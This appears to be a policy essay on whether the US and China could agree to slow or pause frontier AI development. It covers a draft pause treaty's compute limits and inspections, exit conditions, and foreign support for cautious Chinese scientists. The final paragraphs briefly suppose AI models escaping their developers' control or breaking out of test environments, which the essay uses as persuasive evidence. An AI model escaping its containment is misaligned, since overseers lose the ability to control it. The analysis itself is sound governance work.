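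A slowdown would require the two governments to agree on a measure of speed, such as a minimum wait between generations of models or a yearly limit on the growth of training runs. The National Development and Reform Commission, which has spent years building up computing power, would have to ration it. The Cyberspace Administration of China would have to extend its supervision to research inside laboratories. No ministry could impose this on the others, so Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee would have to decide, weighing the reduced danger against the lost progress. If the agreement were a major treaty, the legislature's standing committee would also have to ratify it, and would be very unlikely to refuse.

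Beijing would also have to consider whether Washington could keep its side of an agreement. The Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Trump's party had just lost both chambers of Congress, and the economist Guo Shan says in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that this leaves him less room to deliver what he promises. The tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A Chinese official could reasonably prefer agreements that would do little harm if Washington abandoned them, such as those in the first two rows of the table.

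### A draft treaty for a pause

The most detailed plan for a pause dates from November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote it for MIRI, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. They measure training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. Their plan works like this:

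1. The United States and China form an Executive Council and recruit as many other countries as they can. A technical body under the council handles the details.
2. Members prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
3. Governments find the chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and inspections. They also track new chips from the factory.
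4. Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
5. Inspectors check whether the chips in those facilities are running existing models, which remains legal, or training new ones. At first this requires physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips might do part of the work.
6. Members also ban research that would make AI much more capable with the same chips, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.
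7. Countries that refuse to join face export controls and sanctions. If they still approach superintelligence, the members disrupt their work.

A rough calculation shows why the fourth step matters. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training. A small hidden cluster of 16 could therefore break the rule on approval in about a week, by reaching 10²² FLOP, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ and break the main prohibition.

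DeepSeek trained R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed limit. DeepSeek could keep selling R1 but could not train another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues expect the council to revise the thresholds, because better algorithms make models of a given size more capable. That problem has grown since they wrote, because AI now does some of the research that improves the algorithms.

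China would get some things it wants. Under the plan, the United States would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, and China would be one of two founding members with equal status. A two-power agreement is somewhat at odds with Beijing's speeches about the UN, but the council can add members. The Ministry of State Security would dislike foreign inspections, but it might welcome the chance for Chinese inspectors to enter American computing centres.

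The plan assumes that Beijing knows, or can find out, where its chips are, including those in the computing centres of local government companies. Some Chinese companies obtained American chips in breach of US export controls, so declaring those chips would mean admitting the breach to Washington. An amnesty could solve this problem, but the plan would have to include it from the start.

It also assumes that Chinese engineers would talk to inspectors. China punishes people who reveal state secrets and often decides afterwards what was secret. Sharp China's *The Limited Potential for a Pacing Deal* notes that a law broadening the use of exit bans took effect in September 2026, so a whistleblower might not be able to leave. Interviews would work much better in California than in Hangzhou, so American negotiators would want more physical inspection to compensate.

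Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. They hope to have the text ready for when world leaders become alarmed. This is sensible, but they do not explain how alarm would lead to a decision in Beijing. The 1986 letter to Deng Xiaoping proposed giving ministries money, whereas a pause would require them to give up power and plans, under a leader who has tied his economic policy to AI.

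### How a pause would end

A government considering a pause will want to know how it could get out. Finke (2026) studied this question in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a July workshop in Seoul. Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO agree to cap the computing power used in training, much as in the MIRI plan, and asks what should allow them to raise the cap.

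Earlier treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none defines what would count as success. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave.

Finke therefore compares possible conditions by four standards. A good condition should be accurate, meaning that members meet it only once the danger has really fallen. It should also leave countries in charge of their own affairs, be easy to verify and have worked before. Finke ranks the standards in that order.

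A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it arrives whether or not anyone has made AI safer. Companies that expected the treaty to lapse could spend the time preparing to speed up development once it ended. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments may not want to commit to following its judgment. Finke recommends a mixture, in which the treaty runs for a fixed period and a new organisation, founded at the start, works out the conditions for what comes next. A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances.

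A country leaving the treaty would have to give four months' notice. Finke derives this figure from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty gets enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. The fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so members would have roughly that long to respond. About 28% of 86 existing agreements have a shorter notice period.

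China would worry more about the United States leaving. American laboratories already have the data centres and far more computing power than their Chinese rivals. They could resume training the day the four-month notice period ended, and China could not build a comparable supply of chips in that time. Beijing would probably ask for a longer notice period, or for the right to build computing capacity during the pause without using it for training. Washington would find the second request hard to accept.

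Finke assumes that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. As evidence, the paper cites a statement to that effect signed by leading AI figures in both countries. But the Chinese signatories were scientists, and the Chinese state has not adopted their view of the danger. Finke also defends the assumption as a condition for negotiations to begin at all, which is more reasonable.

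The council of experts raises a similar problem. China would nominate its members, presumably from the institutions in CnAISDA. Chinese scientists speak freely on questions that the leadership has left open, but it would not leave open the question of when to end a treaty. If Beijing wanted the limits lifted, its experts would find it very hard to vote to keep them. Finke also considers a list of technical problems that researchers must solve before the limits are lifted. This would leave less room for political instructions, if the two governments could agree on the list while neither was in a hurry.

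### Can foreigners strengthen the cautious side?

All these plans would be easier if more people in Beijing wanted limits on AI development. Some foreigners hope to build that support by meeting Chinese scientists, sharing evidence of AI's dangers, and urging American companies to hold back so that the scientists can show their government that restraint is mutual.

Contact with foreigners helped to produce CnAISDA, but Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed it largely to gain a seat in international forums. Foreigners could offer that seat. They have nothing comparable to offer in exchange for slower AI development, except perhaps chips.

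Evidence seems to work better than argument. According to Antena 3, regulators, diplomats and academics told the Financial Times that Beijing had grown more worried about its own networks because new models from Anthropic and OpenAI were so good at hacking. But fear of foreign hackers makes the Ministry of State Security want stronger Chinese models, so this evidence may speed up the race. Evidence that a developer's own model can escape its control would be more likely to support caution. It would be most convincing if Chinese testers could reproduce it on a Chinese model.

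The effect of American restraint is nearly untested. Anthropic's postponement of its next model is the clearest example, but it is too recent to prove anything. The American government has shown no restraint that a Chinese scientist could point to. On Trivium's podcast, Schaefer says that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. American companies that slow down while lobbying for tighter chip controls are telling Beijing that China's progress is the problem.

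Foreign support could also harm the people it is meant to help. The police supervise foreign non-profits that work in China, and state media already treat calls for a slowdown as an American scheme. If a Chinese scientist makes the same argument as Dario Amodei, opponents can easily accuse the scientist of serving foreigners. According to Wang, China's AI debate is quiet because it is controlled, not because people agree. If that is right, the scientist could not expect many people to object publicly to the accusation.

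So far the best-known scientists have not visibly suffered for speaking out. Yao kept Xi's favour, and People's Daily printed Zeng's call for a slower pace. But they are eminent, and the state uses their foreign contacts for its own diplomacy. Younger researchers without those advantages may have stayed silent without anyone outside knowing.

The risk to a Chinese scientist probably depends on the kind of foreign support. A joint test that a Chinese ministry has approved gives him useful results to report, but he would have to justify accepting foreign money or being praised in Washington as part of China's "cautious faction". American officials who want to help would do better to take technical evidence to Chinese institutions and let Chinese experts draw the conclusions under their own names.

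They might also look beyond the scientists who already agree with them, since another warning from Zeng would surprise nobody. If an engineer at Zhipu or a hacking specialist at the MSS watched a Chinese model break out of its test environment, their superiors would find it much harder to blame the Americans.
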